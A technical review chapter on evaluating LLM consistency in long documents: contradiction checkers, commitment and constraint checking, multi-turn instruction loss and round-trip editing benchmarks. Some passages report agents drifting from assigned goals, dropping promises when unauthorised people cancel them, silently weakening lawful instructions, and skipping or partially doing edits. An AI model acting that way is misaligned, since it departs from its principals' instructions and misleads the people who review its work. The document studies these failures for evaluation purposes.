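The checker, which also uses o4-mini, has four stages. The first extracts suspicious passages from the story, using a separate prompt for each category. The second compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, the third records the reasoning, both quotations with their positions, and the type of error. The last writes the results to a file in a standard format. Because the checker never lists every claim, a fact that the first stage misses is never compared, much as with a missed alias. The published prompts also have the model return both conflicting quotations in a single answer, so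 the checker is closer to a judge that reads the whole document than to a full extraction pipeline.

Longer stories have more room for errors, so Li and colleagues calculate an error density for each story and average it over all of a model's stories:

density = number of errors ÷ (number of words ÷ 10,000)

GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were about seven times as long, so its error density was 0.113 and GPT-4o's was 0.711. GPT-5 had the lowest density of the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which like GPT-5 dates from 2025, wrote stories of about the same length but had a density of 0.520.

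The checker's overall recall on planted errors was 0.55, but it was 0.35 for errors of narration and between 0.57 and 0.63 for the other categories. The two novelists' figure is 17.1% in the paper's text, but their average in its results table is 13.9%. The higher figure may include everything that either novelist found.

The novelists are a weak baseline for careful human readers because they worked so quickly. The model that wrote the stories averaged 5,424 words per story on the main benchmark. At that length, reading all 200 stories at 250 words a minute would take 72 hours, yet the novelists finished within two days. Unless these stories were much shorter, the novelists must have skimmed them.

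### Newer runs and what the density measures

Later studies have used the benchmark with newer models. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge stories by GPT-5.6 Luna. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* used the same judge on stories that GPT-5 wrote with the paper's memory system. *ConWriter*, by a different Li and colleagues, followed the original protocol on 20 short stories by GPT-5.

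| Study | Writer | Judge | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *Lost in Stories* | GPT-5 | o4-mini | 0.113 |
| Li and colleagues, *ConWriter* | GPT-5, about 3,000 words | Original protocol | 0.314 |
| *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* | GPT-5 with a memory system | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.185 |
| Wan and Chen | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.43 |

GPT-5.6 Luna is unlikely to be nearly fifty times less consistent than GPT-5. The instructions to the judge probably account for much of the difference. Wan and Chen told their judge to report only contradictions that appear after a marker in the story. On 20 test stories, it reported nearly three times as many problems with the marker before the first chapter as it did without the marker. Precision hardly changed, and the share of confirmed errors it found rose from about 38% to 91%. A small change in the setup can therefore alter the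 measured density more than switching to a better writing model would.

The *ConWriter* figure is weak because it comes from just two reported errors. *MUSE* (2026) used another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 38 prompts. Densities are useful for comparing writers within one study, but not across studies.

According to Wan and Chen, the released code calculates density from the number of subtypes with at least one error, so three wrong quantities in a story count once. When they counted every reported contradiction instead, GPT-5.6 Luna's density rose from 5.43 to 7.96. But this method overcounts, because their judge reported each planted contradiction under about four subtypes on average.

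### Length, position and uncertainty

In *Lost in Stories*, errors grew roughly linearly with length, but the correlation was much stronger for some models than for others. It was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Judges also miss a larger share of contradictions in longer texts. When Wan and Chen had a judge check whole stories, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The longest stories were five times as long as the shortest but had only two and a half times as many reported contradictions. Wan and Chen therefore limited the search to contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still letting the judge use everything earlier as evidence.

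With this method, they tested stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had written chapter by chapter from a running summary. They found 9.2 contradictions per 10,000 words in 10,000-word stories, 10.9 in 20,000-word stories and 11.8 in 100,000-word stories. The first rise is expected because the opening chapters of a short story have little to contradict. The later rise is small, so errors accumulated at a nearly steady rate. When the model kept structured records of characters, past events and unresolved plot threads instead of a summary, the 100,000-word stories had 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words. Records like those used in a contradiction search can therefore also help prevent errors during writing.

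Li and colleagues also recorded where each error occurred. The original fact typically appeared 15 to 30% of the way through the story. They place most contradictions at 40 to 60%, but five of the seven subtypes in their main table have averages below 40%. The average gap between the original fact and its contradiction was 31% of the story for geography, 24% for quantities and 5% for shifts in the narrator's perspective. In the safety plan, a 24% gap would be about 14 pages. Two passages picked at random are a third of a document apart on average, so most of these contradictions were nearly as far apart as random passages. The true gaps may be longer if the checker tends to miss distant pairs.

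A possible warning sign is the writing model's own uncertainty. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the K most likely next tokens:

H = −(p<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>K</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>K</sub>)

If the model gives "80" and "85" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Li and colleagues found that, in stories by two small Qwen3 models, average entropy was 12% and 19% higher in the passages with errors than in the whole text. They suggest running a consistency check whenever entropy passes a threshold.

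A difference in averages doesn't show how many errors a threshold would catch, or how many correct sentences it would flag. Entropy is also high wherever a writer has a free choice, such as a new character's name. But it may be very low if the model wrote 85 bar on page 41 because it had already written 85 on page 30. *ConWriter* uses uncertainty more cautiously. A high score leads to extra checks on a scene but does not trigger a rewrite by itself. Auditors can rarely use the signal, because a finished document doesn't include the writing model's probabilities.

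### ContraDoc and FlawedFictions

ContraDoc, a 2024 dataset, contains self-contradictory documents from several fields and consistent ones for comparison. According to *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), each self-contradictory document has exactly one sentence that contradicts the rest, in one of eight ways. The simplest is negation, as in "Zully donated her kidney" and "Zully never donated her kidney". In one test, GPT-4o identified 79% of the self-contradictory documents but flagged 30% of the consistent ones. Llama 3.2 90B identified 61% and flagged 34%. Both models are now old. A detector can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason, so an auditor should require it to quote both conflicting passages.

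*Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) introduces FlawedFictions, a benchmark of stories with automatically planted plot holes, which it defines as continuity errors. It also looks for such errors in summaries and modern adaptations written by language models. Plot holes can be harder to find than direct negations because a reader may have to work out what a passage implies. For example, to see that a relief valve that opens at 90 bar conflicts with a pressure limit of 80 bar, a reader must know that the valve should open before the pressure exceeds the limit. A search that compares values of the same attribute would miss this conflict, because the opening pressure and the limit are different attributes.

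### Contradictions in real policies

The policies and contracts in *CLASH* resemble a safety plan much more than fiction does. Sami and colleagues planted 100 contradictions in the local government's policies. The search stage kept 92 of them, along with 214 false alarms, and GPT-5.1 then judged each remaining pair. When it saw only the two clauses, it confirmed 81 real contradictions and 29 false alarms. When it also saw the five clauses before and after each one, it confirmed 76 real contradictions and only 5 false alarms. General rules often have their exceptions in the next sentence, so the extra text can show that two clauses don't conflict. The true precision was somewhat lower than these figures suggest, because Sami and colleagues did not count false alarms that involved a planted clause.

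The system missed 24 contradictions. The search failed to find 8, and the judge rejected the other 16, mostly because it classified the two clauses as applying to different situations. For a safety auditor, losing five real contradictions to avoid 24 false alarms may be a bad trade. The auditor could keep the rejected pairs on a second list and read the ones about dangerous equipment.

Both a simpler judge and a more elaborate one did worse than GPT-5.1 with context, which had an F1 of 0.840. A conventional classifier trained to label pairs of sentences as contradictory scored 0.611, and a judge that could run its own searches scored 0.690. Sami and colleagues suggest that the extra material gave the searching judge unrelated information, which it used to explain conflicts away.

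The system also found five contradictions that nobody had planted. One university regulation allows the dismissal of employees without permanent status and gives them no right to file a grievance, while another lets them file one if the university applies a regulation wrongly. In a set of US federal personnel policies, one volume gives people on a re-employment list priority over military spouses, while another requires managers to select the spouse if they are among the best qualified. These finds are valuable because most test cases are artificial. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations in which 87% of the conflicts were synthetic. But the five finds don't show how many other contradictions the system missed.

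### When a whole-document judge works better

The alternative to a pipeline is to give an LLM judge the full document and ask for every contradiction. This avoids the grouping stage, where a pipeline can lose an alias, and lets the judge combine three or more claims. Wan and Chen inserted pairs of conflicting statements into stories of up to 100,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported 119 of the 120 pairs under the right category, including all those about 101,000 words apart, but it also reported 6 of 24 consistent pairs as contradictions. A weaker judge found 93% of the contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. The inserted statements were conspicuous, so subtler ones would probably be harder to find.

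Sami and colleagues compared the two approaches on contradictions within single documents. The whole-document judges, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, found more than 90% of the contradictions, but fewer than 14% of their reports were correct. Their F1 scores were between 0.20 and 0.23, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 for the pipeline. A stronger judge might raise far fewer false alarms.

Sami and colleagues consider so many false alarms impractical for human review. Their reported ratio works out at three or four per document for the local government's policies, which averaged only 18 clauses. At the same rate per clause, a safety plan with 1,200 claims would produce about 240 false alarms. An engineer who spent a minute on each would need four hours, less than a third of the time for one reading with ESA. That seems acceptable for a chemical store, but not for hundreds of routine policies.

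For a single plan that fits in a strong model's input, a whole-document judge is therefore probably the better first choice. The pipeline is better for collections too large for one prompt, for weaker models and for documents with so many contradictions that a judge stops listing them too early. It also produces a table of extracted claims, so an auditor can check whether the limit on page 41 is filed under tank 4, while a judge that reports no contradictions leaves no comparable record to inspect. If the budget allows, an auditor could run both and have a model check each reported pair of claims with the surrounding text.

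## Checking commitments and stated constraints

A contradiction search compares statements, so it cannot detect that a plan leaves out the leak test it promised for tank 7. A constraint such as a ban on night work applies to every shift, repair and delivery in the plan, and a single exception breaks it. To check a commitment or constraint, an evaluator has to list every case it covers and look up each one.

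### What to record about each rule

Researchers who study interacting computer programs have a standard notation for commitments. In *Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems* (2014), C<sub>x,y</sub>(ant, csq) means that a debtor x owes a creditor y the outcome csq whenever the condition ant holds. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four parts to promises that an AI assistant makes in a team's chat. It also adds the set of people who may cancel each promise, which contains the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy allows. Rank alone is not enough, so by default a manager cannot cancel a promise made to someone else.

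The condition that makes a promise due deserves its own entry because a promise can be kept at the wrong time. For example, a leak test in a safety plan comes too late if it is scheduled for the week after a crew fills the tank. In *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) record the event that makes each story element due for resolution. This distinguishes resolutions that come too early from ones that never come. When GPT-4.1 mini read book summaries a piece at a time, it detected 58.0% of the resolutions with a prompt that mentioned the setups and 69.8% with these records.

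The records for the two rules could look like this:

| | Leak test | Night-work ban |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Section 2 of the plan | Company's instructions |
| Who is bound | The plan's writer and the crew | Everyone who works at the store, including contractors |
| Who is owed | The company | The company |
| Trigger | A crew is about to fill a tank for the first time | The plan schedules any work |
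| Scope | Tanks 1–12 | All work between 22:00 and 06:00 |
| What fulfils it | A leak test for that tank before filling | No working time within those hours |
| What may cancel it | A written exemption from the company, for example for a tank that is out of service | A written decision by the company |

To check a commitment, a checker looks for content that should be present, and to check a ban, it looks for content that should be absent. For example, if a plan must include a leak test for a tank and must not use a night shift, the checker should find the test and no night shift. If it overlooks the relevant passage, it will report a kept commitment as broken or miss a violation of a ban. In *ConWriter*, Li and colleagues accordingly count the required changes that a scene omits separately from the forbidden changes that it introduces.

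### Listing the cases and reporting the unresolved ones

Extracting rules is much like extracting claims, but exceptions are easy to lose. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that extracted 3,896 rules from 115 company documents, with 82.6% coverage and a 3.2% hallucination rate. The system sent 28.6% of the rules to human reviewers, mostly because those rules captured the main case but missed edge conditions. If an extracted rule leaves out an exemption for out-of-service tanks, every such tank triggers a false alarm.

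The evaluator then lists the cases without looking at how the plan treats them. The list of tanks should come from the store's equipment register or, if there isn't one, the plan's inventory. A program that took it from the test descriptions would list only the 11 tanks that have a test description and report that all 11 pass. For the ban on night work, the list contains every scheduled job, and the program has to compare each job's whole working period with the banned hours, because a shift from 15:00 to 23:00 starts at a permitted hour but includes an hour of night work.

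Suppose the plan schedules 40 jobs. The program finds that 37 are outside the banned hours and one shift starts at 23:00, but two repairs have no time at all. These two are neither violations nor passes. Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents*, built a checker that keeps such cases apart. A model extracts the facts that a rule requires, and a fixed program combines them in this order:

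1. If any fact violates the rule, the result is "does not meet".
2. Otherwise, if any required fact is missing, the result is "missing information".
3. Otherwise, if any fact is uncertain, the result is "uncertain".
4. Otherwise, the result is "meets".

If the model returns nothing about a required fact, the program records that fact as missing, so a missing answer can never count as a pass. The checker sends unresolved results to an expert.

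Under this scheme, tank 7's leak test is "missing information". *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly does not count insufficient evidence alone as a verified violation when one agent delegates work to another. An auditor who searches all 60 pages can be sure that the plan omits the test, but not that the crew will skip it, because the test might be in a separate maintenance schedule.

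The fixed logic cannot correct a model that misreads the document. Mushkani and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol on 160 tasks from 29 construction projects and found that false passes remained common. Asking a model five times helped little, because agreement between its answers poorly predicted whether they were right. The scoring may have contributed, because in most task types an empty list of defects meant "meets", so a model that overlooked every defect would pass the document. An evaluator can guard against this by requiring a quotation for each case that passes, such as the sentence that describes tank 6's test.

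### Rules for a program, rules for a judge and vague rules

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, distinguish logic constraints, which a program can check, from semantic constraints such as tone or topic, which a language model has to judge. Their system has a model write a short program for each logic constraint and a separate judge prompt for each semantic one, then combines the verdicts. It significantly outperformed LLM judges on a new benchmark of 820 labelled examples.

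In the safety plan, a program can count the tanks, compare dates and find any pressure above 80 bar. It cannot determine whether "the crew will look tank 7 over before filling" describes a leak test, so a judge decides that. Model-written code can also be wrong without crashing. For example, a program that compared only starting times would approve the shift from 15:00 to 23:00.

*LongWeave* (2025) makes style rules easier to check by giving the model facts in a form that breaks them. For example, the model might receive "7 apples" where the rule requires "seven apples". It has to use the fact in the correct form, so the evaluator knows exactly what to look for.

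Judges are fairly accurate on clear rules, but their mistakes add up over a long list of cases. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested judges on answers that models had written deliberately to obey or break a rule. GPT-oss-120B flagged 98.8% of the violations but also wrongly flagged 11.5% of the answers that obeyed the rule. In a plan with 300 cases, three of them violations, a judge with these rates would probably flag all three, along with about 34 cases that obeyed the rule. Accidental violations may be harder to recognise than deliberate ones, and the test covered rules about language, style, format and numerical limits, not content such as working hours.

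Neither a program nor a judge can settle whether a plan follows an instruction to "keep costs reasonable". A program needs a threshold, and the instruction has none. Judges may disagree, and nothing in the plan can show which of them is right. Canaverde and colleagues removed subjective rules from their benchmark by keeping only rules on which three judges agreed in at least 70% of contexts, so their accuracy figures don't apply to vague rules. An auditor can ask the company for a testable version, such as "no purchase above €5,000 without approval", and should keep the rule on the list of unresolved cases until the company supplies one.

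### Adherence in long outputs

Early researchers had trouble checking long outputs. In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) collected 20,000 human-written texts of about 2,000 to 5,000 words and had a model write, for each text, an instruction that could have produced it, with about ten constraints. They found the LLM judges of the time unreliable on long texts and used human readers to check whether their models followed the constraints.

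Pham and colleagues also had a model alter each constraint slightly so that the text no longer satisfied it. They did this to train a model, but evaluators could use the same method to create violations without editing the document. For example, if evaluators replaced the night-work ban with a ban on morning work, a good checker should report every morning shift in the plan.

*LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) made long texts easier to check by fixing in advance where each rule applies. In one task, a model describes a 100-floor skyscraper with a gym on floor 34, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9 and a garden on every tenth floor from the 20th. Ten models wrote texts with target lengths of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, though the two closed models could attempt only the shorter length. Adherence to the rules declined once the output passed about 4,000 tokens, and models did worst on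 rules that recur at intervals. Qwen2-72B fulfilled 27.1% of the specific instructions in the 16,000-token version and 21.7% in the 32,000-token version.

Measured adherence depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts the parts a model never wrote. In the longer version, Phi-3.5 fulfilled 62.9% of the instructions for the parts it did write but only 6.0% of all the instructions, because it completed just 7.4% of the document. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an average of two sections when asked for 100, yet an LLM judge scored the content of its stories at 88.7%. Models can also fall short of length targets. In *LongWeave*, most models missed the requested length by more as the target rose, and Qwen-long averaged 1,734 tokens at the longest target, 8,000. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current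 ones, but an evaluator who grades only the text a model wrote would still overlook what it left out.

Adherence may decline because of the number of rules as well as length, since longer documents usually come with more rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) kept the output to a short essay and varied the number of rules from 10 to 160. A program checked every rule in 4,800 essays by five models. Adherence fell as the number of rules grew and had leveled off by 80. A study of long documents should therefore vary length and the number of rules separately.

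### Rules that arrive during a conversation

People often develop a plan over many messages and add rules as they think of them. Canaverde and colleagues simulated this with 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| Rules | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, given at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
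| Three rules, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |

Part of the drop in the last row comes from the scoring, because a turn counts as correct only if it obeys every current rule, and by the end there are three rules instead of one. When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its initial level, then often fell faster than before. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on the age of a rule as well as the length of the conversation.

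In the earlier study *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per message. The performance of 15 models fell by an average of 39%. Their best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers.

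Models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the lower scores when they arrived over several messages. Repeating every piece at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 90.9% it reached with the list alone. Someone who has added rules to a safety plan over many messages should probably start a new conversation with the full list instead of repeating the rules in the old one.

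Newer models still do worse when they receive instructions in pieces. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), this lowered the scores of five models by 0.137 (Luna) to 0.224 (Qwen), with the older GPT-4o at 0.193. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do it. Training results partly support this. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer until the final turn by imitating its own single-turn answers, which raised its accuracy from 44.7% to 71.7%.

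### Goal drift in agents

Goal drift is the tendency of an agent, a model that takes actions over many steps, to move away from the goal it was given. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profits, while news and emails favoured a competing one, such as reducing emissions. The drift score, which runs from 0 (no drift) to 1, compares the share of the budget invested in line with the goal against the share in a run without that pressure. When simply told to maximise profits, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift significantly.

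Arike and colleagues also gave some agents a temporary goal and measured whether they later sold the shares they had bought to pursue it. They scored failures to sell as a separate category, drift through inaction. An auditor reading the agent's trade log would find no bad trade to flag, just as the safety plan has no faulty sentence about tank 7's leak test.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. A model editing a plan that already contains several night shifts might similarly treat them as a precedent and add another.

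According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift is hard to detect because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions". Checking each action on its own would therefore miss it, much as checking a document page by page misses a silent inconsistency. A full context window is not always the cause of such failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model broke down in some runs, with no clear link to how full its context window was.

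### Forgetting, reinterpreting and revising a rule

The 23:00 shift on page 52 could have three explanations. The model may have lost track of the ban on night work, or it may have interpreted "night work" as production only, which would allow a maintenance shift. In both cases the error is silent, and page 52 looks the same. The model may instead have revised the rule openly by writing that the company has lifted the ban, which a reader can see and check. None of these explanations by itself shows an intent to break a rule.

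Models often fail to carry out a promise even when nobody has cancelled it. In Wei and colleagues' test, six models with no policy on cancellations failed in this way in 8 to 64% of runs. Some of these failures came from one type of task with incomplete instructions, but the conclusions about cancellation held when that task type was excluded.

An agent can also lose a rule when software compresses its history into a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked user rules in coding sessions. Among the rules that came up again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 it had kept (19%). This difference could be due to chance. Another 24 dropped rules never came up again. Similarly, losing a ban on night work would do no visible harm until the agent had to schedule a shift.

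Models are more likely to reinterpret a rule when its wording is ambiguous. Menon and colleagues compared two versions of their trading instructions, one of which explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including shares it already held. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only with the explicit version, while most other models improved slightly or not at all. The researchers could not tell whether the models were unsure what the goal meant or had read it in a way that suited their existing preferences. Evaluators could run a similar test on the safety plan by adding "including maintenance" to the ban and generating the plan several times with each wording. If the night shifts disappear only with the new wording, reinterpretation is the more likely explanation. Reminding the model of the original rule would be a better test for forgetting.

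Even an openly stated change to a commitment is valid only if the person making it has the authority to do so. Without a policy on cancellations, Qwen3.8-27B dropped a promise in 89% of runs when a colleague of the promise's recipient cancelled it directly, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. So a note in the plan that a contractor has cancelled tank 7's test doesn't show that the cancellation was valid. Models can also lose track of a valid cancellation. When the promise's recipient cancelled the task, Qwen3.5-9B often acknowledged this and then carried out the task anyway, which happened in 69% of runs.

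Wei and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by having the agents keep a ledger of their promises and giving them a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel what. gpt-6-luna handled 49% of cases correctly with the policy alone and 83% with both. An auditor could keep a similar ledger for the safety plan, recording the date and author of every change to a rule, and treat the original rule as binding until someone with authority confirms the change.

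## Round-trip editing tests

A round-trip editing test measures how many errors a model adds when it edits a document, whereas the methods described so far detect errors in an existing document. The evaluator has the model make an edit and then reverse it, and compares the result with the original. The two should have the same content, so nobody has to write a reference answer.

Round-trip editing tests are based on back-translation, in which a system translates a text into another language and back. Translation researchers use back-translation to produce training data, and some also use it to judge a system when they have no human translation to compare with. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban and colleagues applied the idea to long chains of edits with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52.

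### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files, one for each expense category. It then receives those files with an instruction to merge them into a single ledger. Suppose the original ledger has 200 entries, and while splitting it the model leaves out a taxi fare and copies a payment of $1,250 as $1,520. The merged ledger has 199 entries, one with the wrong amount. Comparing it with the original reveals both errors, without anyone having to work out what the category files should have contained.

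Splitting the ledger can also lose the order of the entries, and then even a perfect model couldn't restore that order. Laban and colleagues avoid this by telling the model to record the information that would otherwise be lost, for example by saving the original order in an extra file.

Each step takes place in a new session. Laban told VentureBeat that the models don't know whether a step is forward or backward, so they have to do the merge as a separate task. The test suits models better than people because a bookkeeper who had just split the ledger would remember it.

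If M is the model and s<sub>0</sub> the original document, round trip number i works like this:

t<sub>i</sub> = M(s<sub>i−1</sub>, forward instruction)

s<sub>i</sub> = M(t<sub>i</sub>, backward instruction)

reconstruction score = sim(s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>i</sub>)

The function sim measures similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same content. Each round trip starts from the result of the previous one, but sim always compares the new result with the original document, so uncorrected errors add up. Ten round trips count as 20 interactions.

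### Comparing content instead of wording

A restored ledger may have different spacing and still be correct. For each domain, Laban and colleagues therefore built a parser, which turns a document into structured data such as a list of ledger entries, and a function that compares two such structures. According to VentureBeat, they could reuse existing software libraries in 30 of the 52 domains.

The researchers tested each comparison by removing known amounts of content. For example, if 20 of a ledger's 200 entries are missing, the score must be 0.90 or lower. They also checked the lowest-scoring outputs for correct documents that the parser had rejected over a formatting detail, and adjusted the parser to accept them.

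Like an average over segments, the score measures how much content is lost but not how serious the loss is, so an auditor would also need the list of differences.

Laban and colleagues also checked whether a simpler measure could replace the parsers. They tested this on restored documents within 20% of the original's length, because a document that has lost half its text will score low on almost any measure. The best alternative was GPT 5.4 as an LLM judge. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.474 with the parser-based scores, which when squared means it captured about 22% of the variance. Measures that compare characters or words captured about 16%. When the sample also included documents of very different lengths, the judge captured 40%.

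The text-matching measures tended to penalize harmless changes of wording, while the judges overrated documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The parsers also miss some changes, which may account for some of the disagreement. The judges gave only an overall rating from 0 to 100, and might do better if they had to list every difference between the two versions.

### What 19 models preserved

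DELEGATE-52 has 310 work environments in 52 domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible tasks, and some related files that the model doesn't need. Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten round trips, cycling through the tasks. On average, the models lost about half the content. The table shows the three best models.

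| Model | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a drop of ten points or more in one round trip | Share of all losses due to such drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 73.1% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98% in only 11 of them, and Python code was the only domain where most models reached that score. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, repetitive and highly structured documents were preserved better than ordinary prose, so a safety plan is probably among the harder documents to edit.

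The length of a 60-page plan would make the decay worse. In a smaller experiment with GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 97.3% after one round trip and 91.4% after ten, while documents of 10,000 tokens scored 90.1% and 59.9%. The plan might be three times as long as the longest of these. Irrelevant files also did more harm as the edits went on. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points after ten.

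Letting models run code and edit files directly lowered the final score by an average of 6 points across the four GPT models that Laban and colleagues tested this way. Laban told VentureBeat that this happened because the models couldn't write reliable programs for so many formats and fell back on rewriting whole files. Laban recommends narrower tools, such as a function that moves an entry within a ledger. The model then can't miscopy the amount, because it never has to retype it.

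### Why the loss slows down

GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after the first round trip and 71.5% after the tenth. If it had lost the same proportion on every trip, its final score would have been 0.943<sup>10</sup>, or 56%.

| Interactions | Score at a constant rate of loss | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 6 | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| 10 | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| 14 | 66.3% | 74.6% |
| 20 | 55.6% | 71.5% |

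Part of the reason is repetition, since an environment with five tasks runs out of new ones halfway through the ten round trips. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat one task for all ten, it scored 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when it cycled through several tasks on the same documents. Repeating an edit often reproduces a result the model has already reached, so it creates fewer opportunities for new kinds of error. Laban and colleagues therefore expect that scores would have been even lower with ten different tasks in every environment.

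The decline in average fidelity also slows over time if some documents decay faster than others, even when each document's rate is constant. Suppose half the documents lose 10% of their remaining content in every round trip and the other half lose nothing. The average is 95% after one round trip and would be 60% after ten if it kept falling at the same rate. But after ten round trips the first half retain 35% of their content and the others retain 100%, so the average is 67%. Something similar probably happened in DELEGATE-52, because 45% of GPT 5.4's runs never had a drop of ten points or more.

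The loss continued more slowly in a run extended to 100 interactions. GPT 5.4 lost 27 points in the first 20 interactions and another 14 in the remaining 80, ending at 58.7%. The extra interactions only repeated earlier tasks, so a model that kept receiving new requests might do worse.

In any one document, most of the decline usually comes in sudden, large drops. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least ten points in one round trip a critical failure, and such failures account for about 80% of GPT 5.4's losses and a larger share of every other model's. A document may come through several edits nearly intact and then lose a large part of its content in the next. Finding no errors after the first few edits is therefore little reason to trust the later ones. Checking after every edit would catch most of the large failures and show which edit caused each one, but a ten-point threshold would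 miss small errors, such as a single altered pressure limit.

### Content that is wrong instead of missing

To separate deletion from corruption, Laban and colleagues first calculate coverage, the number of elements in the restored document divided by the number in the original, up to a maximum of 1. Then

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − reconstruction score

If a ledger of 200 entries comes back with 190 and a score of 0.80, its coverage is 0.95. Of the 0.20 lost, deletion accounts for 0.05 and corruption for 0.15.

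Deletion caused 70 to 73% of the loss for two weak models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Better models therefore leave errors that are harder to notice, because wrong amounts in a ledger don't make it visibly shorter the way missing entries do. The formula may exaggerate this pattern. If a model drops one entry and invents another, the count stays the same and the formula counts the whole loss as corruption. A separate analysis that categorized individual failures found a smaller difference between models, with deletion making up 28 to 43% of failures.

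### What a high score can hide

Two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model converts the safety plan's pressures from bar to pounds per square inch (psi) and back. The correct factor is about 14.5, so 80 bar is 1,160 psi. If the model uses 14 in both directions, it writes 1,120 psi and then restores 80 bar. The score is perfect, but anyone who used the converted plan had the wrong limit. Laban and colleagues consider exact cancellation very unlikely because models' errors are partly random. Their argument is reasonable for a dropped ledger entry but less so for a consistent misunderstanding like this one.

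A model can also get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged. To see how often models avoided the work, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps, sampled from runs with both high and low scores. Models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, but only part of it in 16.7%. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

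The problem could be larger with some newer models. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without saying so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, against an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. The study tested single drafts, not repeated edits, but if a model softened a rule in the forward edit and the backward edit restored the original wording, the round-trip score would not show the change.

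Some edits are wrong because they change too little. If an engineer lowers a tank's limit from 80 to 75 bar, the setting of its relief valve may have to change as well. A model that changes only the limit leaves the plan inconsistent, but changing the limit back to 80 restores the original exactly. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests for this error by changing a fact in a scientific manuscript and checking whether the statements that depend on it are updated correctly. Even the best of the five editing systems it tested missed about 30% of the harder dependent changes.

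A low score is ambiguous too, because it doesn't show whether the forward or the backward step caused the error. Evaluators can partly solve both problems by saving the intermediate document and checking a sample by hand.

### Rewriting without an inverse

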